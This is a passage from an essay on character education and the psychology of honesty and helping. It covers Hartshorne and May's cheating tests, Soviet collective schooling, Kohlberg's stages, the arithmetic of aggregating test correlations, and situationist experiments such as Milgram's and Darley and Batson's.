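Teachers also drew large conclusions from small projects. Just before the code, The Virginia Teacher printed an account of kindergarten children who made little books about George Washington, with drawings of hatchets and cherry trees. The writer concluded that the project had trained them in good citizenship and helped to form good habits. What she had actually observed was that they enjoyed making the books. (The story they were illustrating, in which young Washington owns up to damaging a cherry tree, is almost certainly an invention of one of his early biographers.)

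### Did research end the movement?

Between 1928 and 1930 the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the Character Education Inquiry, which found that a child's honesty in one situation was a poor guide to her honesty in another. The Inquiry is usually said to have ended character education. Fairchild (2006), in *Character Education in the United States*, quotes the historian B. Edward McClellan's judgement that it "overthrew conventional theory and practice". This account seems plausible because character education had almost disappeared from the American curriculum by the 1950s.

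The education researcher James Leming compared this story with reports from schools during the period and found little support for it. Throughout the forty years, schools described a mixture of direct teaching and indirect, pupil-centred methods, and the mixture hardly changed after the Inquiry came out. The reports only show what schools said they were doing, which may not match what happened in class. But if the findings had persuaded schools, we would expect at least the reports to change.

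Leming and McClellan may both be partly right, because academics could have lost faith in character education while teachers carried on with it. Jessup (2013) finds that some character training also survived in the materials of "life adjustment" education, a mid-century reform that taught practical skills and prepared pupils to be citizens. Still, a study that schools ignored for ten years is unlikely to be the main reason they later dropped character education.

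### The Soviet collective

Nazi Germany used schools and youth organisations to shape character, but the most ambitious state programme was in the Soviet Union. Its best-known theorist was Anton Makarenko, a Ukrainian teacher who ran colonies for homeless and delinquent young people in the 1920s and 1930s. He had them work together in detachments, each with its own commander.

Makarenko thought that educators should train a child's relations with the group. In a passage quoted in the Soviet text *On the Evils of Individuality*, he speaks of designing the personality by organising the child's life and dealings with others. According to CYC-Net (2009), he had little patience with theorists who thought heredity and environment decided how a child turned out, or who told teachers to follow the child's nature. His main evidence for his method was his own account of the colony, written as a novel.

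Soviet schools applied similar ideas to ordinary children. The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner observed these schools and described them in 1962, and the sociologist A. Gary Shepherd summarises his account in *Moral Conformity in Open and Closed Groups* (1976). Each child belonged to a row, a class and a school. Rows competed with each other, as did classes. Teachers rewarded or punished the group rather than the individual. Pupils reported each other's misconduct to the group and criticised their own faults in public. If a pupil copied in a test, her whole row could be punished, so her classmates had a good reason to stop her.

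### Bronfenbrenner's moral dilemmas

Bronfenbrenner then tested whether Soviet children really did push each other towards the conduct that adults wanted. He gave schoolchildren in Moscow and in Ithaca, New York, a set of short stories in which friends urge the child to do something adults would disapprove of. The children had to say whether they would go along. They answered under three conditions. In one the researchers told them that nobody would see their answers, in another that their parents would, and in the third that their classmates would. A higher score meant that a child was readier to do what adults approved of. The first Soviet children came from boarding schools, and Bronfenbrenner later added a sample from day schools. Shepherd gives the average scores:

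| Children | Number | Nobody would see | Parents would see | Classmates would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet boarding schools | 188 | 13.82 | 15.62 | 15.04 |
| Soviet day schools | 165 | 11.81 | 12.49 | 12.32 |
| United States | 158 | 2.43 | 2.96 | 1.27 |

The Soviet children scored far higher in every condition. The thought of classmates seeing their answers raised the Soviet boarding pupils' average by 1.22 points and lowered the American average by 1.16. Bronfenbrenner (1970) argues in *Two Worlds of Childhood* that children turn to their friends mostly because their parents have withdrawn from their lives. He did not think American children simply found their friends more attractive.

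The gap between the boarding and day schools fits the idea that the collective affects children more when they spend more time in it. But the two kinds of school may have taken children from different sorts of families.

Results from other countries make it harder to attribute the Soviet scores to collective upbringing alone. Hungary and Poland both had Communist governments, but Hungarian children averaged 14.06 across the three conditions, close to the Soviet boarding pupils, while Polish children averaged only 6.14. The Polish children's scores also fell by about three points when they thought classmates would see. In Israel, children from kibbutzim, which also raised children collectively, averaged 1.56, while city children averaged 1.50. Bronfenbrenner and his colleagues replied that the kibbutz was a less pure case of collective upbringing and that its culture allowed more independence.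 That could well be true, and it would mean that the result depends on what the group demands as well as on how much of the child's life it controls.

A bigger weakness is that the children only said what they would do. Even when the researchers promised that nobody would see the answers, an adult gave the test. In a related study, German children gave more adult-approved answers when their teacher was in the room, while American children did not. The Soviet children may have reacted like the German ones, or they may not have believed the promise.

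Shepherd adds that most of the stories tested only whether a child would refuse to join in mischief. He wrote new ones about helping someone, and gave the enlarged test to 487 Mormon, Catholic and public school children in the United States. The Mormon children, whose community he considered the most closed, were the best at refusing. They had no advantage on the stories about helping, except when they thought their parents would see. The differences were often small, but they suggest that a close-knit group may be better at teaching children what not to do than at teaching them to help.

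### Values clarification

American schools took up moral education again after 1966, and this time the leading theorists told teachers not to moralise. In *Values and Teaching*, published that year, Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon proposed values clarification, a method that trained pupils in how to choose values without prescribing which ones. Teachers led pupils through seven steps, which included choosing a value freely after thinking about the alternatives, affirming it in public and acting on it repeatedly. Teachers kept their own opinions to themselves and respected whatever values the pupils arrived at.

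The method was very popular with teachers, and ASCD reports that one handbook sold 600,000 copies. Critics called it relativist. If Daniel went through all seven steps and decided that winning mattered more to him than honesty, the method would give his teacher no grounds for telling him he was wrong. Researchers also tested whether the method changed pupils' thinking about values, their self-esteem, their attitudes to school and their behaviour, as its theory predicted. For any one of these, seldom more than a fifth of the studies found the predicted change.

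### Kohlberg's stages and the "bag of virtues"

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg wanted schools to train moral reasoning. He gave people dilemmas, most famously about a man who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, and he scored their reasons and not their choices. He concluded that reasoning develops through six stages in a fixed order. At each stage, a child in Ruth's class might give a different reason for not copying:

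1. The teacher would punish me.
2. If I don't copy from Daniel, he won't copy from me.
3. My parents and friends would think badly of me.
4. A school can't work unless everyone keeps the rules.
5. Fair tests are an arrangement that we would all agree to.
6. It would be unjust, whoever gained or lost by it.

Kohlberg dismissed traditional character education as a "bag of virtues" that each educator fills as he likes. The lists do vary. Franklin included silence and chastity, while Hutchins chose good health and teamwork. Kohlberg also thought that the names of virtues conceal disagreements, since an act that one person calls loyal may look dishonest to another. And he took Hartshorne and May's results as evidence that people don't have the general traits these names are supposed to describe.

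The variation between lists of virtues is a weaker objection than it seems, because almost all of them include some form of honesty and fairness. Most also include justice, which Kohlberg himself put at the top of his stages of moral development. An Aristotelian would agree that the names of virtues alone can't guide anyone, and would say that people therefore also need practical wisdom.

In Kohlberg's classroom method, pupils discussed moral dilemmas and heard arguments from one stage above their own, which were meant to unsettle their current reasoning and draw them up to the next stage. An ASCD review reported that about 80 per cent of the studies that lasted a semester found a modest average gain, of a quarter to half a stage. But none of the studies in the review measured behaviour, and other research has found only weak links between reasoning and conduct. One study of pupils aged roughly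 nine to fourteen found that those at stage 2 had more conduct problems than those at stage 1 or stage 3. Moving a class from stage 1 to stage 2 might therefore make it harder to manage, although this correlation can't show that the new reasoning causes the problems.

### Just-community schools

In the late 1970s Kohlberg turned to the rules that a group makes for itself. In a "just community", pupils and teachers discussed the school's real problems, agreed on rules and enforced them. Researchers followed one such school in Massachusetts, the Cluster School, for four years. It had trouble with race relations, stealing, drugs and absenteeism, and the pupils' conduct eventually improved in all of these except drugs. The pupils didn't share the teachers' view that the school needed a rule about drugs, so the community never adopted one.

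Like the Soviet schools, the Cluster School used pressure from other pupils, but its pupils had a real say in the rules, as the failure over drugs shows. It was a small alternative school, and most schools would find it hard to copy. Better conduct at the school could have come from the rules and the other pupils, and might not have continued at home.

### The revival since the 1990s

In the 1990s American educators went back to teaching virtues by name. *Character, Public Schooling, and Religious Education, 1920-1934* (1997) describes a "flurry of interest" in character at the time, including William Bennett's best-selling *The Book of Virtues* and a new profession of consultants to schools. From 1995 the federal government paid for pilot projects in the states. One widely used programme, Character Counts!, teaches six "pillars" that are largely consistent with Hutchins's views: trustworthiness,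 respect, responsibility, fairness, caring and citizenship.

Much of the early evidence was as weak as it had been in the 1920s. ASCD describes a Texas institute that claimed to have reached as many as 18,000 classrooms and reduced drug use and vandalism, but offered only testimonials as evidence. In Los Angeles, evaluators telephoned 25 school administrators, who said that every kind of reported discipline problem had decreased. A study in Weber County, Utah, used comparison schools and found that problem behaviour fell by a factor of two and a half in the programme classes while it rose in the others. But the figures for the programme classes came from the teachers running the programme. Researchers have since tested many school programmes in randomised trials.

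In Britain the revival came later and owed more to Aristotle. The Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues, which opened at the University of Birmingham in 2012, treats practical wisdom as the virtue that coordinates the others. In 2019 the Department for Education published guidance to help English schools review their character education, but did not make the subject compulsory. School inspectors also grade how well a school supports pupils' personal development. They kept this grade and added well-being to it when they introduced new report cards in November 2025. That month the government announced that primary schools would have to teach citizenship under a new curriculum due to begin in 2028.

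In the United States, the states make most of these decisions. Texas and Florida, for example, require schools to teach a list of character traits. In 2025 Texas and Arkansas followed Louisiana in ordering schools to display the Ten Commandments in classrooms, roughly what the critics of the 1916 competition had wanted. Families in all three states sued. The federal Department of Education announced in September 2025 that it would prioritize "patriotic education" when awarding some grants.

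## Is a person who is honest in one situation honest in the next?

The classic evidence comes from Hartshorne and May's Character Education Inquiry. Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and May, a psychologist, started it in 1924 at Teachers College, Columbia University, with money from John D. Rockefeller. Their sponsors had been discussing for years how to measure objectively what moral education achieved. Hartshorne and May gave children chances to cheat, lie and steal, and recorded what they did.

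The 10,865 pupils in the study of deceit each took about four hours of tests, according to Fairchild. They came from 23 populations, including a suburb with both very rich and very poor families, a crowded immigrant district, several private schools and an orphanage. Many were about ten to fourteen years old.

### How the tests worked

Hartshorne and May drew up ten requirements for a good test. For example, the situation had to be natural, arouse no suspicion, and put no more moral strain on a child than ordinary life did. They also wanted the examiner to avoid deceiving the children, which is hard to reconcile with tests that worked only if the children didn't know about them. They admitted that no technique met all ten.

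One method the researchers tried was to give neighbouring pupils slightly different versions of the same test, so that anyone who copied would write down wrong answers. Meanwhile, an examiner ignored the class and read a newspaper. The researchers dropped the method because they couldn't tell who had copied, even with a seating plan.

They had more success with the method from the invented trial at Ruth's school. They secretly copied the pupils' papers, had the pupils mark their own work in a later lesson with an answer key and no supervision, and then counted the changed answers. Other tests relied on results that a child was very unlikely to get without cheating. In one, a child had to complete a puzzle with her eyes shut, and the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096.

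To test for stealing, the examiner gave each child a box containing puzzles and a dime. He showed the class another puzzle that needed a dime, but he didn't ask them to solve it and never mentioned the coins in the boxes. The children then put their boxes in a large container at the front of the room. The researchers had numbered the boxes to match the seating plan, so they could check whose dime was missing. To test for lying, they asked the children whether they had cheated.

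Hartshorne and May's finished set of tests gave children 22 chances to cheat in classwork, but only four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. It also included three chances to steal and 46 questions that a child could answer falsely. They said that they had measured deception only in the types of situation they had studied.

They later tested generosity and self-control in similar ways. In one test, each child was given a pencil case of ten items as a present and could put as many of them as she liked into an envelope for children who had none. Secret marks on the items showed who had given what. In another, each child did a series of written tests next to a small combination safe. The safe held a penny for any child who could open it, but the examiner told the class not to touch it until the end, and he checked the dials six times during the tests.

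### Why Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of habits

Children's honesty on one test was only weakly related to their honesty on the others. If honesty were a single general trait, the most honest children on one test should also have been among the most honest on the rest. Later writers usually quote 0.23 as the average correlation between two tests. At that level, a child's result on one test would help only slightly in guessing her result on another.

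Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait. In their view, a child learns specific habits, such as not copying in arithmetic, and whether she cheats depends on the situation, what she has learned in similar situations, and whether she sees what her act implies. They called this the doctrine of specificity. They thought children adapted to the standards of each setting, and wrote that "many a boy has three vocabularies", for Sunday school, the dinner table and the alley. They found that any consistency the children showed was present before the fifth grade and did not increase much by the eighth.

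Supervision clearly affected cheating. Time reported that in an early series of tests May ran on 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school, 3 per cent cheated even when teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters began passing notes.

The doctrine also fit a theory that the researchers' colleagues already held. Edward Thorndike, who directed the institute that housed the Inquiry, thought that learning carries over only between tasks that share elements, and May said much the same about moral habits at a conference two months before the first volume came out. May had three years of results to draw on by then. But a correlation of 0.23 is above zero, and researchers with a different theory might have asked what the tests had in common.

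### Did children who knew right from wrong behave better?

Most character education in the 1920s assumed that children who learned moral rules would be more likely to follow them. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, a series of articles by Hartshorne and May (1927), compared children's answers about right and wrong with their behaviour. One question asked about John, who cheated on a test to help his class win a contest for high grades. Of the 358 children who answered it, 299 said John was wrong, and 72 per cent of those 299 had cheated at least once in the researchers' tests. Only 14 children thought John was right, and 13 of them had cheated.

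Children who scored higher on the moral knowledge tests tended to cheat less, but the correlations were mostly weak. They ranged from +0.03 to −0.40, and most were between 0 and −0.3.

The tests of moral knowledge were questionable. It is hard to decide which answers to ethical questions are correct, so Hartshorne and May started with the opinions of a class of sixty graduate students and overruled the students when they disagreed with them. One question was about Henry, who saw a bully hit a little boy and knocked the bully down. Among the graduate students, 45 per cent thought Henry was entirely right, as did 85 per cent of one sixth-grade class. Hartshorne and May gave full marks only to children who said he was wrong. A child's score therefore partly measured how far she agreed with Hartshorne and May, which could weaken its link with her conduct.

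They also looked for questions that would distinguish honest children from dishonest ones. They compared 25 children who had never cheated with 25 who had cheated at about three out of every four chances, and picked the questions that the two groups answered most differently. These questions separated the original groups well. But when the researchers tried them on the 25 most honest and 25 most dishonest children from a new group of 500, the difference was small enough to be chance by their standard. Much of the original difference had probably come from the schools, because the honest children were from a private school with an unusually good moral tone and the dishonest ones were from an institution for children from broken homes.

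Children who scored higher on a test of what a child should do in various situations tended to cheat only slightly less (a correlation of −0.18), but when the averages of 16 classes were compared, the correlation was −0.80. Differences in intelligence between the classes explained little of this. Averaging alone does not produce such a jump, because random classes would give about the same correlation as individuals do. Hartshorne and May thought that something shared by the whole class, such as its teacher or its traditions, was improving both the children's answers and their behaviour. They doubted that this counted as growth in character, because the two improvements were not connected in the minds of individual children. If they were right, a child might behave worse after moving to a different class.

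### Clubs and Sunday schools

The Inquiry also found that children who belonged to clubs that were supposed to teach honesty cheated about as much as children who didn't. Sunday school pupils, however, behaved more honestly than other children.

Neither result can show what the training did, because nobody assigned the children to these groups at random. Sunday school pupils may have come from better-off homes, and Hartshorne and May found that honesty was strongly related to a family's social and economic position. If parents had enrolled their most troublesome children in the clubs, the clubs might have helped by bringing them up to average. Still, nobody could find the visible difference that the clubs had promised.

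Hartshorne and May thought the usual ways of teaching ideals probably did little good and might do harm. They did not tell schools to stop teaching ideals, but recommended giving pupils regular opportunities to practise honest conduct and study its effects on other people. This is closer to Aristotle's habituation than to reciting a moral code, though Aristotle expected practice to produce a general virtue.

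### Can a general trait produce weak correlations?

Two tests of honesty can correlate weakly even if they measure the same trait. Suppose that 100 children take two tests, that 50 of them cheat at spelling, and that five of those 50 are the only children who steal a dime. The children fit a single scale of honesty perfectly, since anyone dishonest enough to steal is also dishonest enough to cheat. Yet the correlation between cheating and stealing is only 0.23, because 45 of the 50 cheats didn't steal. Most of the Inquiry's tests recorded how much a child cheated as well as whether she did, so this effect can't explain all of its low correlations. But a study that mixes small temptations with large ones can make people look more inconsistent than they are.

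The psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the Inquiry's results in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), using only the more reliable tests. He concluded that children have some general tendency towards honesty across situations, though he agreed with Hartshorne and May that people are not simply honest or dishonest. Even low correlations can support this conclusion. If six tests all correlate with each other at 0.23, a single component can account for about 36 per cent of the differences in scores, compared with 17 per cent for the largest component if the tests were unrelated.

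Nelson, Grinder and Mutterer (1969) placed 106 sixth-graders in six situations that tempted them to break rules. Differences between the children explained about 15 to 26 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ. This agrees well with the Inquiry's results, because when scores are on a common scale, the share of variance that comes from persons roughly equals the average correlation between tests.

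The other three quarters or more came partly from the situation, partly from chance, such as whether a child was tired that day, and partly from differences in what tempts each child. Daniel, who cares about marks, may be most tempted in an exam, while another child may not care about marks but badly want a dime. Both respond to their situation, but no single feature of it would explain what they do.

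### Why ten tests predict better than one

Calling a child honest can still be useful, even though her honesty on one test predicts little about her honesty on another, because her average over many tests is much more informative. A short calculation shows how this averaging, called aggregation, works.

Imagine that Ruth's score on any test is her usual level of honesty plus something peculiar to that test on that day. If tests correlate at 0.23, differences in children's usual levels make up 23 per cent of the variance in scores and the peculiar part makes up 77 per cent. When we average ten tests, the usual level stays the same, but the peculiar parts largely cancel out, and their variance falls to a tenth, or 7.7 per cent of the original total. The usual level now accounts for 23 parts out of 30.7, or about 75 per cent. This share is the reliability of the average, and it is also how well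 the average should correlate with the average of another ten tests of the same kind. For *k* tests with an average correlation of *r*, the general formula is:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

However, averaging helps much less with predicting what Ruth will do next. Her behaviour on a new test depends partly on things specific to that test, and averaging her past results can't cancel their effect. The correlation between an average and one new test is the square root of the product of *r* and the average's reliability. No matter how many tests we average, this correlation can't exceed the square root of *r*, which here is 0.48.

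| Tests averaged | Correlation with another average of as many tests | Correlation with a single new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

If Ruth is in the more honest half of her year on ten tests, she has about a 77 per cent chance of being in the more honest half on the next ten, but only about a 64 per cent chance on the next single test. Her head teacher could reasonably use her record to guess how her conduct over the next year will compare with other pupils', but it would be much less useful for guessing whether she will own up to a broken window tomorrow.

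By the same arithmetic, a training programme that makes children slightly more honest in general could easily go unnoticed on one test but show up clearly in an average of ten. But an average is less useful when a single act matters, as it often does. A club choosing a treasurer wants to know whether he will take the money the one time he could get away with it, and evidence that he is honest on average would not be much reassurance.

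Even a reliable average may not measure honesty. The Inquiry found that more intelligent children cheated less, perhaps because they had less need to or were quicker to suspect a trap, so an average over many classroom tests would reflect intelligence as well as honesty. And since most of the Inquiry's tests took place in classrooms, a child with a high average might be honest about schoolwork but not about money.

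### Mischel's ceiling and Epstein's answer

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that low correlations were a problem for theories of personality in general, not only for honesty. Measures of a person's traits rarely correlated above about 0.30 with what the person did in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Doris and other situationists later combined this finding with experiments on helping and obedience.

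Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that Mischel's ceiling mostly resulted from measuring too little. He compared judging character from a single act to measuring intelligence with a single question. When he averaged people's feelings and behaviour over many days, the averages from one set of days correlated with those from another far more strongly than Mischel's ceiling would suggest. He accepted that single acts usually remain hard to predict.

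Mischel and Philip Peake replied in 1982 that Epstein had mostly shown that people do similar things in similar situations from one day to the next, which nobody doubted. This was a good reply to part of his argument, because averaging Ruth's Friday tests would give a better measure of her stability but not of her consistency. To measure consistency, researchers have to average across different kinds of situation. The formula works for those averages too, but if the correlations are lower, it takes many more situations to get a reliable average.

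### Traits as averages of daily behaviour

The psychologist William Fleeson has tried to reconcile the two sides. In whole trait theory, which he developed with Eranda Jayawickreme, a trait is the whole range of a person's behaviour over time. Honest people sometimes say misleading things, but less often than other people do. The theory also tries to explain why each person's behaviour varies, mainly by her goals at the time. Someone may say something misleading on Monday to avoid blame and be frank on Tuesday to change a friend's mind.

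Researchers test this with experience sampling, in which people report several times over days or weeks what they have just been doing and feeling. Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher reported in 2009 that questionnaires on the main personality traits correlated 0.38 to 0.53 with the average of a person's reports, but only 0.18 to 0.37 with a single report. The aggregation formula predicts such a gap.

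In 2025 a team of psychologists and philosophers applied the theory to truthfulness in six studies with 2,797 participants in all. They wrote a questionnaire covering beliefs, feelings and motives as well as behaviour, so that someone like Daniel, who tells the truth while wishing he could lie, should score differently from someone who isn't tempted. Then they asked people how truthful they had been in particular conversations.

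In one study, 199 people recalled up to ten situations that the researchers had chosen, such as trying to avoid blame or having to give someone bad news. About 90 per cent of the variance in truthfulness was between situations for the same person, and about 10 per cent was between people. In another study, 181 people reported on their own conversations twice a day for three weeks, and differences between people made up about 52 per cent of the variance in truthfulness.

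The two results differ so much partly because of how the researchers collected the reports. They chose the ten situations because some encourage frankness and others don't, which makes the situation look important. In daily life people choose much of their own company and conversation, so their circumstances vary less. The reports from daily life could also exaggerate differences between people, since some may rate themselves as honest whatever they said. The share of honesty due to the person probably has no single value, because it depends on which people and situations the researchers compare.

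The questionnaire predicted averaged reports quite well in both of these studies, with correlations a little above 0.5. In the study with the ten chosen situations, its correlation with single reports was 0.25. But people were describing themselves in both the questionnaire and the reports, so someone who likes to think of herself as truthful could give flattering answers in both. In a further study, people reviewed the previous day and said they had been completely honest in 81 per cent of the episodes they rated. That figure may be accurate, but people who lie easily could also have lied to the researchers.

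Only one of the six studies tested the questionnaire against behaviour. In that study, 295 people rated a badly written essay for the researchers, then learned that the writer had recently lost a close cousin, and rated it again for the writer to see. If the second rating was higher, the researchers counted the difference as a kind lie. Questionnaire scores had a correlation of −0.07 with these lies, too small to distinguish from zero, and didn't predict how truthful independent judges found people's written comments. After the researchers allowed for scores on a broader questionnaire about honesty and humility, people who called themselves truthful did tell slightly fewer kind lies. A single act is a hard test for any measure of character, and many people think that an honest person may tell kind lies. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the high correlations between self-reports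 as evidence about conduct.

### What happens when researchers watch adults cheat repeatedly?

Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, measured whether the same people cheated in three different tasks. They analysed results from 63 students at a German university, most of whom studied sport. In one task, the students looked at 80 pairs of pictures and earned three cents for each pair in which they reported a difference, although 40 of the pairs were identical. In another, they threw balls into a bucket and wrote down how many went in. In the third, they held a chin-up for as long as they could and reported their time. The experimenter left them alone for the throwing and the chin-up, but a hidden camera recorded what they did.

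About half the students overstated their results in each task. The table compares how many tasks each student cheated in with what we would expect if every student had a 49 per cent chance of cheating in each task, regardless of what they did in the others.

| Tasks in which the student cheated | Students observed | Students expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8.5 |
| One | 28 | 24.2 |
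| Two | 17 | 23.0 |
| All three | 10 | 7.3 |

With only 63 people, these counts are too close to chance to show that some students were consistently more honest than others. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the numbers of cheats in each task add up to 103 cases but the counts in the table add up to only 92. Some of the cases may have been honest mistakes, since a student who overstated her total by one hit counted as a cheat.

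Leisge and colleagues concluded that the amount of cheating was stable across tasks. They measured how widely each student's three scores spread around that student's own average, and found that the spread was not significantly larger than a small threshold. But that result doesn't show that people are stable, especially in a small group. The average spread was 0.501, where zero would mean perfect consistency and about 0.67 would mean the tasks were unrelated. This implies an average correlation between the tasks of roughly 0.25, almost the same as the figure usually quoted for American schoolchildren in the 1920s.

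The students had also filled in a questionnaire on honesty and humility, which did not significantly predict whether they cheated or by how much. Students who scored higher on a scale measuring how far people try to give socially approved answers tended to overstate their results by more.

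## Do small changes in a situation defeat good character?

Weak correlations like Hartshorne and May's show that a person's conduct varies from one occasion to the next, but not what makes it vary. In the 1960s and 1970s, social psychologists looked for causes by changing one detail of a situation and counting how many people still behaved well. Some seemingly trivial details made a large difference. From the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these experiments to argue that most people don't have the kind of character that moral training aims to produce.

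### Four experiments

In 1972 the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin tested whether finding a dime made people more likely to help a stranger. They left a dime in the coin return slot of a public telephone in a suburban shopping plaza for some callers but not others. As each caller left, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers in the way. Doris (1998) reports in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* that 14 of the 16 callers who found a dime helped her (88 per cent), compared with one of the 25 who didn't find one (4 per cent). Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap, but with only 41 people its true size is uncertain, and rates of 70 and 15 per cent would also fit the data.

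Later researchers had trouble getting the same result. *Feeling Good and Helping* (1973) reports two field studies in which an unearned reward did not make people measurably more helpful. *Dimes and Helping* (Weyant and Clark, 1976) reports that people who found a dime were no more likely to post an apparently lost letter. FORRT's database of replications lists Weyant and Clark's study as a failed replication in its entry *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, though the study repeated a later dime experiment, not the one with the dropped papers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges the problem but cites many other studies in which mood had a similar effect on helping. So a good mood probably does make people more helpful, but I wouldn't expect finding a coin to make them 22 times as helpful.

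Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who had presumably thought more than most people about helping others. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk, and the researchers put some of them in a hurry. On the way, the students passed a shabbily dressed person slumped by the side of the road. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006), 63 per cent of the unhurried students helped, against 10 per cent of the hurried ones. Some of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man whom a priest has passed by. The topic of the talk made no significant difference, but with only 40 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

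In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room, as if a bookcase had fallen on her, followed by cries of pain. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Psych Web's *Bystander Apathy* describes an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané with a similar result. Students overheard what they took to be another student having an epileptic seizure, and 85 per cent responded when they thought nobody else could hear it, but only 31 per cent did when they thought they were in a group of six. Personality measures had little to do with who helped, according to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*. Latané and Darley thought that people in a group feel less responsible because somebody else might act, and that other people's inaction holds them back when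 they are unsure what is happening.

Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience are the most famous of the four. In the most cited version, an experimenter told each participant to test a man in another room and give him a stronger electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. At 270 volts the man screamed in agony and demanded to stop, and his pleas later became hysterical. Eighty per cent of participants went to at least 270 volts, and 65 per cent went all the way to 450. Milgram also asked other people to predict how far they would go themselves. Their average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go beyond 300. They thought at most 1 or 2 per cent of people would give the maximum shock.

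Ethical rules now make it hard to repeat Milgram's experiment in full. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts. At that point 70 per cent of his participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version.

### What Harman and Doris concluded

Harman and Doris used these and other experiments in a two-stage argument. The first stage (steps 1 to 3) is about people, and the second (steps 4 and 5) is about a theory of ethics.

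1. If most people had the traditional virtues or vices as global traits, careful experiments would show most people behaving as those traits would lead them to behave.
2. Careful experiments don't show this.
3. So most people don't have the traditional virtues or vices as global traits.
4. Aristotelian virtue ethics assumes that people commonly have such traits, and that these traits help to explain what they do.
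5. So Aristotelian virtue ethics relies on a mistaken psychology.

Step 2 is about how much minor features of a situation changed people's behaviour, not just whether people behaved badly. This troubled Harman and Doris because a compassionate person's help shouldn't depend on whether she has just found a coin. Most of those who found a dime did help, as did most of those who heard the scream alone. In another version of Milgram's experiment, two authority figures gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and the participants stopped at once or one step later, so they were hardly cruel.

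The researchers observed each person in only one condition, so nobody knows what a caller who found a coin would have done without it. But if the groups were alike, the percentages set limits on how many people would have helped with or without a coin.

| Experiment | Helped in the easier condition | Helped in the harder condition | Would have helped in both, at most | Would have helped only in the easier one, at least |
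|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dime or no dime | 88% | 4% | 4% | 84% |
| Unhurried or hurried | 63% | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| Alone or with a passive stranger | 70% | 7% | 7% | 63% |

These limits are uncertain because the samples are small, but they support step 3 fairly well for compassion. They don't rule out lasting differences in compassion between people. Nearly all drivers slow down on ice, and the most cautious ones may still be the slowest. To find out whether the same people are always the most helpful, researchers would have to observe them repeatedly, as Hartshorne and May did with honesty. However, being more compassionate than others isn't enough to have the virtue, since the kindest person in a group that ignores a scream may still not be kind.

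Doris allowed that a few people might be truly virtuous, and that the rest could each have many local traits, some good and some bad, such as being "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". Harman went further in 1999, when he wrote that there might be no such thing as character. In *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), he was more cautious, writing, "I do not think that social psychology demonstrates there are no character traits." He now said that the experiments should make us less confident that such traits obviously exist. He also argued that personal experience can't settle the matter, any more than a psychotherapist's own experience can show that his therapy works.

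The second stage of the argument also changed. In 1998 Doris argued that Aristotelian psychology had serious problems as a description of people. By 2002 his main objection seemed to be that virtue ethics is of little practical use to the many people who lack the traits it describes.

### Were the experiments good enough?

One way to resist the first stage is to question the evidence. The dime experiment has a poor record, and critics want psychology textbooks to drop another of Harman and Doris's examples, the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners. Alfano, in *A plague on both your houses*, goes further and says that the studies most damaging to the idea of virtue replicate worst. He means studies of influences that give a person no reason to act, such as a subtle reminder of physical coldness meant to make her behave coldly. Large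 replication projects have undermined many of these studies, but they didn't test the four experiments described here.

Alfano's distinction between influences that give people reasons to act and those that don't is still useful. He cites research in which eight features of situations explained 24 to 74 per cent of the variance in behaviour, while the main personality traits explained 3 to 18 per cent. But these features include having a job to do and having a chance to deceive someone, which give people reasons to act, good or bad. Being late and getting orders from a scientist are also reasons of a sort. Of the four experiments, only the one with the dime tests an influence that is plainly not a reason, and it has the weakest support.

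Harman and Doris don't need every experiment to hold up, because they rely on the general pattern. Other studies fit that pattern. Church Life Journal's *Neither Virtuous nor Vicious* describes one that Miller cites, in which 80 per cent of people who had just come out of a bathroom helped a stranger, compared with 45 per cent of people walking down a hallway. Sceptics about character also point out that most psychologists in the field accept that behaviour is very sensitive to situations.

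Critics also complain that laboratory emergencies are artificial. In 2019 Richard Philpot and colleagues analysed CCTV recordings of 219 public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, but most bystanders did not. On average about 16 people were present and fewer than four stepped in, or roughly 23 per cent. If each of 16 bystanders decided independently and had only a 7 per cent chance of acting, like the people who sat with a passive stranger, somebody would still act in about 69 per cent of conflicts. A street fight is also easier to recognise as an emergency than a noise from the next room.

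### Did people have good reasons for what they did?

Some philosophers suggest that the people who didn't help were acting on a different virtue. The hurried seminarians had agreed to give a talk, and being on time is considerate. The people who sat with a passive stranger might have trusted his judgement, and Milgram's participants might have put obedience first.

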